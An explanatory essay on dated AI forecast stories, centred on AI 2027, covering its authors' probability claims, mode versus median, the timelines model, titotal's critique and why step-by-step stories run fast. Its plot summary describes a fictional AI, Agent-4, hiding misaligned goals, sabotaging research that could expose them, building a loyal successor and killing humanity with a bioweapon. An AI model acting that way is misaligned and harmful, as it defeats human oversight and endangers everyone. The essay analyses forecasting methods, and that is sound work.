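# Most likely, median or illustrative: what dated AI stories claim about their own likelihood

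## Dated stories about AI and the claims they make about their own likelihood

A dated AI story is a forecast written as a narrative, with a month or year attached to each event in AI's development. The best-known one is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts AI. In it, AI automates coding in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent, meaning much better than the best human at every cognitive task, that December.

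Two of the people who wrote *AI 2027* thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) would more likely than not arrive after 2027. The AI Futures Project defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. When the story was published, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds that AGI would exist by 2028, and Eli Lifland gave even odds that it would exist by 2031. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which the group published in January 2026, reports these forecasts and describes 2027 as only the single most likely year.

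Readers disagreed about whether the group had predicted 2027. In the January post, the authors complain that articles in the *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* implied they had been confident of that year. *Comments on AI 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the title odd because the authors "do not in fact believe this". Scott Alexander, a co-author, uses the word "predicted" himself in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, where he writes that the story "predicted" the quick takeover by coding agents in early 2026.

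Much of this disagreement is about what an author claims by attaching a date to a story, and authors have claimed at least five different things. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers at some point in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Even if 2027 does turn out to be the year, that won't settle the disagreement, because in April 2025 the authors thought a later year was more likely than not.

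Individuals, governments and think tanks all write such stories. Kokotajlo wrote an earlier one alone, *What 2026 Looks Like*, as a blog post in August 2021. OpenAI hired him a year later, and he left in 2024. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page lists three more as examples to follow for anyone who wants to write a rival: *AI and Leviathan*, *A History of The Future* and *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*. Governments and think tanks usually write scenarios in sets. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office, GO-Science, contains five narratives. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, contains another five, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion.

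### AI 2027: the plot and how the authors wrote it

The story opens in mid-2025 with AI agents that look impressive in demonstrations but bungle ordinary tasks. The leading AI company is OpenBrain, a fictional stand-in for whichever real US company is ahead, and its rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain uses its models for AI research, and by early 2026 a model called Agent-1 has made the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster. China begins to nationalise its AI research, and in February 2027 it steals Agent-2's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. In March Agent-3 automates coding. By September OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human, and together they make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 has also acquired goals that conflict with the company's, and it sabotages research that might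 expose them. The safety team notices, a whistleblower leaks the team's memo in October, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

The AI Futures Project wrote two endings that branch from that decision. In the racing ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, governments hand AI more and more authority because its advice is so good, and in 2030 the AI releases a bioweapon that kills nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, goes back to models that reason in readable English, and eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys a small group of executives and officials, who mostly use it well. The AI Futures Project wrote the racing ending first and added the other to show a more hopeful outcome.

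The story's technical plot has four milestones. The dates below are from the racing ending, and the last column is from the AI Futures Project's own summary. That column gives the speed of algorithmic progress relative to humans working without AI, so at 4×, a week's work achieves what would otherwise take four weeks.

| Milestone | Definition | Date | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the best human coder's job on AI research tasks, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | 4× |
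| Superhuman AI researcher | The same, for all cognitive tasks in AI research | August 2027 | 25× |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Vastly better at AI research than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250× |
| Artificial superintelligence | Much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000× |

The group calls the stretch from full coding automation to superintelligence "takeoff"; here it lasts nine months. (Alexander's launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, has superintelligence arriving by early 2028, so even the authors' own summaries differ by a month or so.)

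Some of the definitions have since changed. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the coding milestone is the "automated coder", meaning full automation of coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) define it as met when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Lifland and colleagues define the superhuman AI researcher in much the same way, as roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. A forecast for one of these milestones doesn't automatically apply to another, so an old date and a new one may not be directly comparable.

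AI 2027 took over a year to write. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland dates the first draft to early 2024, when he was doing most of the work and Kokotajlo was helping a bit. Thomas Larsen joined about six months later, Romeo Dean handled the forecasts of computing power and security, and Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. In the foreword to the PDF edition, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they asked themselves "what would happen next", wrote the period up to mid-2025, and repeated this for later periods until they reached an ending. They then scrapped it and started over, many times.

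AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance or technical work. In each exercise, 8 to 14 people spend four hours simulating the development of AGI. The game starts in April 2027 of the story, just after the superhuman coder appears, because the AI Futures Project says this is the last period that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The games have ended in many different ways, including a few in world war.

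The website also has five research supplements, on timelines, takeoff, computing power, security and the goals that AI systems might have. According to Lifland on AXRP, the story was only partly written to fit numbers worked out beforehand. The computing forecast came early and went more or less straight into the text. For AI goals, the authors listed several hypotheses and put the likeliest one in the story. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later. The takeoff numbers influenced the spacing of the milestones, but those two supplements mostly explain the authors' reasoning, and the story is not an output of either model.

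### Mode, median and percentile

A forecaster who doesn't know when something will happen can still divide 100% of probability among the possible dates. That division is a probability distribution. Here is an invented one, for the arrival of some AI milestone:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 24% | 32% |
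| 2028 | 16% | 48% |
| 2029 | 12% | 60% |
| 2030 | 9% | 69% |
| 2031 | 7% | 76% |
| 2032 | 5% | 81% |
| Later or never | 19% | |

The mode, or modal year, is the single most likely year, which in this table is 2027. The median is the date by which the event is 50% likely to have happened. It falls in 2029, because the cumulative probability is 48% at the end of 2028 and passes 50% early the next year. The AI Futures Project also uses the two terms this way. Someone who believed this table could sincerely name 2027 as the most likely year and still offer two-to-one odds that the milestone will not have arrived by the end of that year.

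A percentile works like the median but with a different percentage. The 20th percentile is the date by which the event has a 20% chance of having happened (2027 in the table), and the 80th percentile is in 2032. In Astral Codex Ten's launch post, Alexander suggested that readers treat AI 2027 as an "80th percentile fast scenario". He was ranking outcomes by speed, and a future faster than 80% of the alternatives has a date near the 20th percentile.

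All of this concerns the date of a single event. A story describes a path, or sequence of events, and paths cannot be ordered from early to late as dates can.

### Five things an author can claim

An author who presents a story as the most likely path claims that no other sequence of events, told in comparable detail, is more probable. AI 2027 leans toward this claim on its front page, where the AI Futures Project calls the scenario "our best guess" and says its goal is predictive accuracy.

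An author who calls a timeline a median is claiming that each milestone is as likely to come before its date in the story as after it. The claim can cover the whole calendar or only part of it. A note partway through AI 2027 gives "roughly our median guess" for the climb over the course of 2027 from systems that can mostly do a research engineer's job to systems that beat all humans at everything. It adds that the climb could plausibly go up to about five times slower or faster. This median applies to the pace of events once they are under way, so it can hold even if the starting date is early.

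An author who presents a story as an illustration claims only that things could go this way and that the case is worth thinking about. The Centre for Future Generations chose its five scenarios "not only for plausibility" but also as varied starting points for policy planning. GO-Science identified six critical uncertainties and combined them in different ways to get five contrasting futures.

A branch, or conditional forecast, describes what would follow from a stated event or choice without giving the probability of that event or choice. The slowdown ending is a branch from the committee's vote. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), by other writers, is also a branch. It starts from AI 2027 and changes two premises, and one of the changes gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only a month behind. Numerical forecasts can also be conditional. The AI Futures Project's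 *Timelines Forecast*, the supplement on when a superhuman coder will arrive, assumes no large catastrophe, no serious supply disruption and no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves.

Finally, a story can be a recommendation that people make its events happen. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 sequel, is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

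A single work can make several of these claims at once. The front page of AI 2027 uses the phrases "best guess" and "one of many possible futures" within a few lines of each other, along with a disclaimer that the story is not a recommendation. Readers who take in only one of these will form different ideas of what the authors have committed themselves to, depending on which one they read.

### Why write a story at all

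A table of probabilities would be easier to defend than a dated story. AI 2027 acknowledges the difficulty, calling it an "impossible task" to predict how superhuman AI in 2027 would go and comparing it to predicting the course of a third world war that year. Its authors still think the attempt is worthwhile, just as it is worthwhile for the US military to game out a conflict over Taiwan.

Their main argument is that writing a story forces writers to commit to specific hypotheses. Lifland complained on AXRP that plenty of people say some sort of AI takeover could happen but are "not really gaming out what that would actually look like". A narrator can't just say that the AI has the wrong goals, because the plot depends on which goals it has. The authors chose to have their AI systems come to value, for their own sake, things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as knowledge and influence.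 Lifland recalled giving that hypothesis a probability of maybe 10% or 20%, but other people could examine the guess and build on it.

According to the AI Futures Project, working through a whole sequence of events also helped its writers notice questions and connections they had missed, and sometimes changed their minds about how likely a possibility was.

Dated stories also make it easier to disagree precisely. Someone who thinks AI 2027 goes wrong can point to the month where it happens, which is hard to do with a general statement that AI may be dangerous. The AI Futures Project encouraged such criticism by offering $100 on its website for an error, at least $250 for an argument that would have substantially changed the scenario, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative. Concrete predictions can also be checked later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did a first check in February 2026 in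 *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, where they write that they had put a lot of effort into making the predictions falsifiable.

The remaining reason for telling a story is that it reaches more people. People will finish a story when they would give up on an abstract argument, and Lifland said that to many of them the subject "feels more pressing or real" in that form. He also acknowledged that vague statements are more likely to be true than detailed ones. The team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail, which is a weaker standard than being probable. The main complaint against stories of this kind is that by making a future feel more real, they may also make it feel more probable than it is.

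## The most likely year and the median year

The invented forecast with a mode of 2027 had its median in 2029, and in most forecasts of when a technology will arrive, the mode also comes before the median. If the median is five years away, the event can happen at most five years before it, but it can happen twenty or fifty years after it, or never. Half of the probability therefore has to fit into the next five years, while the other half can spread over decades, so the single most likely year is usually within those five years.

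### A worked example

Suppose that in April 2025, the month AI 2027 came out, a forecaster thinks the wait for some AI milestone follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. This distribution suits someone who thinks the event is as likely to take less than half the median wait as more than double it.

Two numbers fix the curve: μ, the average of the logarithm, and σ, its standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the forecaster is. Let the median wait be 5 years, so that μ = ln 5, and let σ² = ln 2, which makes σ about 0.83. (There's nothing special about this σ, except that it makes the numbers come out round.)

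| | Formula | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | exp(μ − σ²) | 2.5 years | October 2027 |
| Median | exp(μ) | 5 years | April 2030 |
| Mean | exp(μ + σ²/2) | 7.1 years | Spring 2032 |

The mean comes last because a few very long waits pull it up. The mode comes first because of how calendar years sit on a logarithmic scale. The year between a 2-year wait and a 3-year wait makes the wait half as long again, while the year between 10 and 11 adds only a tenth. An early year therefore covers a wider slice of the bell curve than a late one. In the formula for the lognormal's density, this shows up as a division by t, the length of the wait:

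f(t) = exp(−(ln t − μ)² / 2σ²) / (t σ √(2π))

The density peaks where the slope of its logarithm, −1/t − (ln t − μ)/(σ² t), is zero. Solving gives ln t = μ − σ², and this t is the mode in the table.

On the bell curve, the mode lies σ standard deviations below the middle, so the chance that the event has happened by the mode is Φ(−σ), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. Here Φ(−0.83) is about 20%. The event has about a 13% chance of happening in the year centred on the mode, from April 2027 to April 2028.

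The forecaster can therefore make three statements without contradiction. Late 2027 is the most likely time for the milestone to arrive. There is a 20% chance that it will have arrived by then. It will probably arrive later, and there is a 20% chance that it will take more than ten years. Someone who hears only the first statement will get a very different impression from someone who hears only the last. 2027 is also less than one percentage point more likely than 2028.

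For a given median, the mode falls earlier when the forecaster is less certain. The next table keeps the median at 5 years and changes only σ.

| σ | Mode | Chance of arrival by the mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.7 years | 40% |
| 0.5 | 3.9 years | 31% |
| 0.83 | 2.5 years | 20% |
| 1 | 1.8 years | 16% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 years | 7% |

If a forecaster becomes less certain but keeps the same median, their most likely date has to move earlier. This is an odd property for a headline number, because an early most likely date may mean that the forecaster has evidence the event is close, or just that they have very little idea when it will happen.

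### Two weaknesses of the mode

The mode also changes when the forecaster measures time differently. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps multiply the wait by equal factors, the example is again a symmetrical bell curve, with its peak at the median of 5 years. The most likely date is now April 2030, though the forecaster's beliefs haven't changed. The most likely window of time also depends on how the windows are measured. Among windows one year long, the most likely is close to the one from 2 to 3 years, with 13% of the probability. Among windows that end at 1.5 times the wait at which they begin, the most likely runs from about 4.1 to 6.1 years, with 19%. The median is the same on both scales because taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the dates. A story told month by month has a good reason to use the ordinary calendar, but that reason comes from storytelling rather than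 from anything about AI.

The other weakness appears when the chance of the event is the same every year, provided it hasn't happened yet. If that chance is 10%, the first year gets 10% of the probability, the second gets 9% (a 90% chance of getting that far, times 10%), the third gets 8.1%, and so on. The mode is the first year, and the median is in the seventh. With a yearly chance of 1%, the median is 69 years away, but the mode is still the first year. If the event doesn't happen that year, the mode moves to the next one. Someone with the 10% view will therefore name the coming year as the most likely one every January until the event happens, each time with a 90% chance of being wrong by their own estimate.

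This is roughly the position of someone who thinks AGI depends on one unpredictable insight. For them, the most likely year gives no information about when AGI will arrive.

So a story dated to the mode should also give the chance that the event will have happened by that date. Lifland set a similar condition in a reply to *Comments on AI 2027*. He wasn't sure whether the mode or the median was the better choice for a story, provided there was "substantial probability by the modal year", which he put at about 20% or more for every author of AI 2027. His condition rules out the 1% case. At about 20%, the least confident of those authors is close to the forecaster in the worked example.

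### The timelines model

The model that the AI Futures Project published alongside AI 2027 shows how far apart these statistics can be. Lifland built it with Nikola Jurkovic, then a part-time intern at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied further estimates. The model covers only the first milestone in the story, the superhuman coder. Under the project's quite strict definition, an AI company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has human research engineers, and each copy must do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

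The first of the two variants, "time-horizon-extension", continues a trend that METR found in the length of tasks AI can handle. An AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take skilled humans an hour. In early 2025 the longest 80% horizon was 15 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Lifland and Jurkovic's central estimate was that the horizon doubles every 4.5 months. In METR's data, it doubled every 7 months over 2019–2025 and every 3.5 months in the last part of that period, though with few data points.

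They then had to decide how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's central estimate was a month and a half of work, while Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland chose such a long horizon partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and partly because METR timed people who were competent but not the best in the world.

The shape of the growth matters just as much. Lifland gave 45% to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to growth that slows down. Jurkovic's weights, in the same order, were 50%, 40% and 10%.

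A rough calculation shows how much this choice matters. Going from 15 minutes to ten working years, at 2,000 hours a year, takes about 16 doublings. If each takes 4.5 months, the horizon reaches ten years in about 73 months, in spring 2031. If each takes 10% less time than the last, it takes about 37 months, until spring 2028. Jurkovic's lower bar requires only 10 doublings, which puts the two shapes about 15 months apart instead of three years. These figures leave out the effect of AI speeding up AI research. The model includes that effect for every growth shape, so even the "exponential" case bends upwards over time.

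The second variant, "benchmarks-and-gaps", starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. It then adds the time needed to close each remaining gap between that system and a superhuman coder, such as handling huge codebases or working without ready-made tests. Lifland gave this variant significantly more weight because he thought it useful to model the gaps explicitly.

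The forecasters' medians for the superhuman coder in April 2025 were as follows, with 80% ranges in brackets.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon-extension | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | none |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All-things-considered forecast | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

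The same benchmarks-and-gaps model gives 2027 with Jurkovic's inputs and 2032 with FutureSearch's. Much of the difference comes from the gaps for which there was least data. For learning to work without outside feedback, Jurkovic allowed 3 months of progress at the 2024 rate, Lifland 6 and FutureSearch 18. For gaps that nobody had thought of, the figures were 3, 5.5 and nearly 15 months. Schwarz, in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, gives 2033 as the view of five FutureSearch forecasters, Schwarz included. (By January 2026 the others had drifted towards FutureSearch's date, as FutureSearch recounts, before a major update that April.)

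Lifland's final forecast was also two or three years later than the median from either variant with his own inputs. In the AI Futures Project's January 2026 post, he explains that he gave some weight to the possibility that the model was flawed or incomplete, and some to other methods, which mostly gave later dates.

The time-horizon variant leans the way the worked example does, only more so. With Lifland's inputs its median was August 2027 and its 80% range ran from October 2025 to 2039, so the early end was 22 months before the median and the late end more than 11 years after it. When Lifland revised both variants in May 2025, he listed the modal years beside the medians:

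| Version, with Lifland's inputs | Median | Modal year |
|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon-extension, April | August 2027 | 2026 |
| Time-horizon-extension, May | February 2029 | 2027 |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps, April | December 2028 | 2027 |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps, May | March 2030 | 2027 and 2028 about equal |

AI 2027 depicts "something like our mode", according to its first footnote, which *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* quotes. The story places the superhuman coder in March 2027, which fits the mode of the variant Lifland preferred. The other variant's mode was a year earlier, so the story was slow by that measure.

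Lifland's revision also shows that the most likely year can stay the same even when the median moves a lot. The biggest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which alone added 13 months to one median and 8 to the other. All the changes together moved the benchmarks-and-gaps median 15 months later, but 2027 was still (just about) the most likely year.

### Many simulations or one

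These medians come from Monte Carlo simulation. The computer runs the model thousands of times, drawing new random values for the uncertain inputs each time, and the median is the date by which half of the runs have reached a superhuman coder. A quicker method is to set every input to its own median and run the model once. This gives a single curve that is easy to plot, but the AI Futures Project warns that the resulting date sometimes differs significantly from the median of the full simulation.

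The growth shape causes trouble because there is no median between "exponential" and "superexponential". A single run can use only one of them, and in the rough calculation with Lifland's bar, the choice led to either 2028 or 2031.

Once the shape is fixed, the shortcut works well for the time-horizon variant. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* checks this in its appendix and finds that the date hardly moves. This is because the required horizon affects the date only through its logarithm. Lifland's range for that horizon runs from one month to 1,200 years, a factor of 15,000. Counted in doublings from a 15-minute start, the range is 9 to 23, which is still wide but much more reasonable.

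According to the AI Futures Project, the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* all covered the group's next model in the winter of 2025–26 by comparing the old mode with a single run of the new model at median inputs. The group's forecasts had moved later by then, but the reported delay also included the difference between the two statistics, so it would have been above zero even if nobody had changed their mind. The group called the mistake "tricky", since it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

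### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique calling the timelines model bad. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied briefly at the time and in full that December. They paid $500 each to titotal and Peter Johnson, whose suggestions had led to the May revision.

titotal's main target was the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after it takes 10% less, then infinitely many doublings take only 45 months (4.5 divided by 0.1). The time horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028, and it does so whatever the starting point. AI that could only manage tasks of 15 nanoseconds would get there on the same day as AI that could manage 15 minutes.

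The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. They think the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, so much weaker AI would be further back on the same curve, where doublings are slower. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond example, but it doesn't explain why the figure should be 10%. The authors admit that they hadn't spent much time considering other functions.

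Lifland later tested the curve against his own intuition. He estimated how hard doublings are at different lengths, without looking at what his answers implied for the curve. Each doubling came out about 7% easier than the last when he compared hours with weeks, and about 30% easier when he compared weeks with years. His estimates therefore implied that the curve bent too much at short horizons relative to long ones. He found no better function that was as simple, so he kept this one for the next model, with a central value of 8%.

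The authors moved further away from titotal on how much weight superexponential growth deserves, and now think that 45% was too low. Their main argument is that a superintelligent coder would beat humans at tasks of every length, so its time horizon would be infinite, which exponential growth never reaches. They add that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing one's own mistakes. Going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should therefore be easier than going from one minute to two, which depends more on specialised knowledge.

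If such a coder is possible, the first argument shows that the curve has to bend eventually, but it is much weaker evidence about when. The authors accept that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end, though they think this unlikely. A forecast of the year depends mainly on when the curve bends, because a curve that bends in 2026 and one that bends in 2032 both end at infinity.

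titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it reproduced the past, and it didn't. The reconstructed past contained years in which AI assistance made research slower than having no AI at all. The cause was a bug. The code was supposed to raise the speed of AI research gradually from 1.1 times the human-only rate to 8.5 times, with a halfway value of 1.87. The actual halfway value was 3.06, so the model gave AI too much credit too early. Fixing this alone moved the time-horizon median about 9 months later. It also made the superexponential curve fit the past much better, which the AI Futures Project puts down partly to luck, since nobody had run the test before publication.

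Another complaint was that the benchmarks-and-gaps simulation used dates each forecaster had chosen by judgement, while the write-up displayed a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores. Readers could easily assume that the simulation used the curve's end date. The authors defended the practice and clarified the text, but they "basically agree" with titotal that the RE-Bench step had no point, and they left it out of the next model.

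### The graph

The most public mistake was a graph on the AI 2027 website, in a note about the superhuman coder. The AI Futures Project plotted METR's data points with a curve that rose to a horizon of years by March 2027. Kokotajlo and Alexander later shared versions of the graph when new AI models came out, and suggested that the results fitted their forecast, although Kokotajlo added that it was "way too early to call". titotal pointed out that the curve didn't come from the timelines model.

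The authors conceded this. Lifland had drawn a simplified curve in which each doubling was supposed to be 15% easier than the last, and he ran out of time to replace it with a real run. While preparing their reply, the authors also found that the curve mistakenly applied the 15% to doublings of the horizon's logarithm instead of the horizon itself. They then compared the published curve with the simulated runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the story. It lay at the edge of that group, with faster growth in 2025 than nearly all of them. The intended curve would have been well inside the group.

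The AI Futures Project argues that the error made its case look weaker than it was. A typical run predicted shorter horizons for 2025, so the same new results would have exceeded its predictions by more and looked like stronger evidence for an early date. This seems right, but the larger problem is that the curve showed the pace of the story, which was faster than the authors' own medians. Someone who took the curve for the group's central forecast would have seen a new model landing on it as a sign that progress was on schedule, when by the authors' medians it was a sign that progress was faster than expected.

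### What was left of the forecast

The authors rejected several other criticisms. They think a complicated model is justified when the complications matter, since they would otherwise have to adjust for the same factors by feel. They also think it is reasonable to set inputs by judgement where data is missing. But they agreed with titotal that one can draw many curves through METR's data and get very different dates, and wrote that this part of the critique would have been "very at home on our own blog".

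With Lifland's inputs, fixing the problems titotal and Johnson had found, along with a few smaller ones, moved the time-horizon variant's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project presents this as a substantial change that still leaves 2027 a serious possibility, and 30% is enough to plan around. But while the original 55% would have justified calling 2027 the median year on the basis of that variant alone, 30% justifies calling it the mode at most.

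titotal drew a broader conclusion, which was that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it, and should prefer plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland answers that some decisions depend on a timeline whether or not anyone writes it down. Going to law school costs a lot now and pays off over decades, so a student who ignores AI is in effect assuming that AGI is far away. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models*, a third party's response, takes a similar line: it praises titotal's technical work and finds the philosophical conclusions overconfident. Lifland's point is a good one, but it supports having some probability in mind more than it supports this particular model. A student could get most of the benefit from a rough guess that AGI might come within five years or might take thirty.

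The story was never an output of the model, so neither a bug in the model nor the loss of its early median refutes the story. Two months before publication, Kokotajlo moved his own median from 2027 to 2028, mainly because of the benchmarks-and-gaps argument. The story's dates stayed where they were, partly because moving the plot would have taken a great deal of work, as Lifland told AXRP. The simulations therefore don't justify the precision of the story's dates. Readers who found AI 2027 more believable because it had a quantitative model behind it were crediting the model with a date that the authors had chosen before building the model.

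## Writing a story by choosing the most likely next event

The AI Futures Project wrote AI 2027 forwards, one period at a time, by asking what would happen next. A writer who always chooses the most likely next event often doesn't end up with the most likely story overall. The story tends to be faster and less eventful than the future the writer expects.

"The most likely scenario" causes some of the confusion because it can mean three things. The most likely year is the mode for the date of a single milestone, such as the superhuman coder. The most likely path is the whole sequence of events that is more probable than any other. A writer creates a step-by-step path by picking the most likely next event, treating it as having happened, and repeating the process. When a commenter on LessWrong took the group's "mode" to mean a step-by-step path, Lifland replied that he had only meant the most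 likely year for the superhuman coder.

### The likeliest next step and the likeliest path

In an invented example, an AI company has trained a model far ahead of its rivals' and has to decide whether to release it.

| First event | Second event | Chance of the whole path |
|---|---|---|
| Company releases the model (60%) | Rivals copy it (40%) | 24% |
| Company releases the model (60%) | The government restricts it (30%) | 18% |
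| Company releases the model (60%) | Few customers want it (30%) | 18% |
| Company keeps the model secret (40%) | An employee leaks it (90%) | 36% |
| Company keeps the model secret (40%) | Nobody outside finds out (10%) | 4% |

A writer who picks the most likely event at each step has the company release its model (60%, against 40% for keeping it secret) and then has rivals copy it (40%, against 30% for each alternative). That path has a 24% chance. The most likely path, at 36%, is that the company keeps its model secret and an employee leaks it. The writer misses this path because its first event is the less likely one, but it has the highest overall chance because secrecy nearly always leads to a leak, while a release could lead to any of three events.

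To be sure of finding the most likely path, a writer has to compare whole paths instead of choosing one event at a time. With just two possibilities a month, there are about a billion paths through 30 months, so nobody does this by hand. Another commenter pointed out that language models have the same problem, since always choosing the most likely next word doesn't generally produce the most likely sentence.

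### Why such a story runs fast

Adding dates to the tree creates another problem. Suppose a story has three stages: from today's AI to a superhuman coder, from there to a superhuman AI researcher, and from there to superintelligence. Assume, for illustration, that the stages are independent and that the length of each follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 year and a σ of 0.8. The most likely length of each stage is the mode, exp(μ − σ²), which is about 0.53 years. A story that gives every stage its most likely length therefore reaches superintelligence in about 1.6 years.

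The most likely total is about 2.8 years, not 1.6, because adding the modes of independent stages doesn't give the mode of their total. Each stage here has a mean of 1.38 years and a variance of 1.70, and these do add, so the total has a mean of 4.13 and a variance of 5.10. No simple formula gives the exact distribution of the total, but a lognormal with the same mean and variance comes close. Its σ² is ln(1 + 5.10/4.13²), or about 0.26, which puts its mode at 2.8 years and its median at 3.6. The chance of reaching superintelligence within the writer's 1.6 years is only about 5%.

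This is because a stage can run late by much more than it can finish early. Each stage has a 21% chance of finishing within its most likely length, and all three do so only about 1% of the time. When one stage badly overruns, the others can't save enough time to make up for it.

Splitting the future into more stages of this kind makes the gap wider:

| Independent stages | Sum of the likeliest lengths | Mode of the total | Median of the total |
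|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 years | 0.5 years | 1.0 years |
| 3 | 1.6 years | 2.8 years | 3.6 years |
| 10 | 5.3 years | 12.1 years | 13.2 years |

With very many stages, the total settles near the sum of the means, which at this σ is 2.6 times the sum of the modes.

For AI, the assumption of independence probably exaggerates the problem. Suppose a single unknown, such as how hard it is to improve AI, made all three stages longer or shorter in exact proportion. The total would then be three times the length of one stage, and its mode really would be 1.6 years, but the median would still be 3 years and the chance of finishing within 1.6 years would be 21%. The stages of AI progress surely have some causes in common, so the truth is probably somewhere between the two cases.

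Using medians instead of modes helps, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. If three independent stages each have a median of 1 year, the medians add up to 3 years, but there is only about a 36% chance that the total is that short.

Lifland's own forecasts show the same effect. On AXRP, he put his median for the automated coder at about 2032 and his median for AGI at about 2035, but his median for the time between the two milestones was only about 1.25 years. He explained that this happens when you add two distributions with long tails. Subtracting the first date from the second gives a gap more than twice as long as his median. A story that started from his 2032 median and added his median gap would have AGI arriving in 2033, about two years before his own median for it.

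The effect was similar for superintelligence, where his medians were four years apart but his median gap was two years. He gave that gap about a 20% chance of being longer than ten years, and a long tail like this pushes the later median further out without changing the median gap. The group's forecasts have moved earlier since then, but the gap between the medians will differ from the median gap as long as the tails are long.

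AI 2027 mixes the two statistics. Its superhuman coder arrives near the most likely date. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives a median of about a year, with wide error margins, for getting from there to superintelligence, and the story allows nine months. The forecast starts from a superhuman coder in March 2027, so it doesn't correct for an early start. Superintelligence in December 2027 requires both that early start and slightly faster progress than the median.

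### Why too little happens

Picking the most likely event each month also keeps surprises out of a story. Lifland's example on AXRP was a 3% chance each month that "some super crazy thing" happens. In any given month it probably won't, so a story written this way never includes one. But AI 2027 was published 30 months before October 2027, when the safety team's memo leaks in the story. The chance of no such event in those 30 months is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%, so the chance of at least one is about 60%.

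The world also has more than one kind of shock. If there are three independent kinds, each with a 3% chance every month, the chance of 30 months without a shock falls to about 6%. The most likely number of shocks is then two, but the step-by-step story still has none.

In the tree, the step-by-step writer missed the most likely path. With shocks, the writer finds it, but it is still a poor guide to the future. With one kind of shock, the quiet path, in which no shock happens, has a 40% chance, while a path with a single shock in a particular month, such as June 2026, has a chance of about 1.2%. The quiet path is the most likely single path, but there is a 60% chance that at least one shock happens.

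A LessWrong commenter illustrated this with a picture in which each pixel independently has a 51% chance of being black and a 49% chance of being white. The single most likely result is completely black, but the actual result will almost certainly be about 49% white.

In a small picture of 10,000 pixels, the number of white ones will nearly always be between 4,700 and 5,100. The all-black picture is about 10⁸⁵ times as likely as any particular picture with 4,900 white pixels, but nobody will ever see it because there are so many more mixed pictures. The commenter added that correlations between neighbouring pixels, or between successive events in a story, don't remove the problem.

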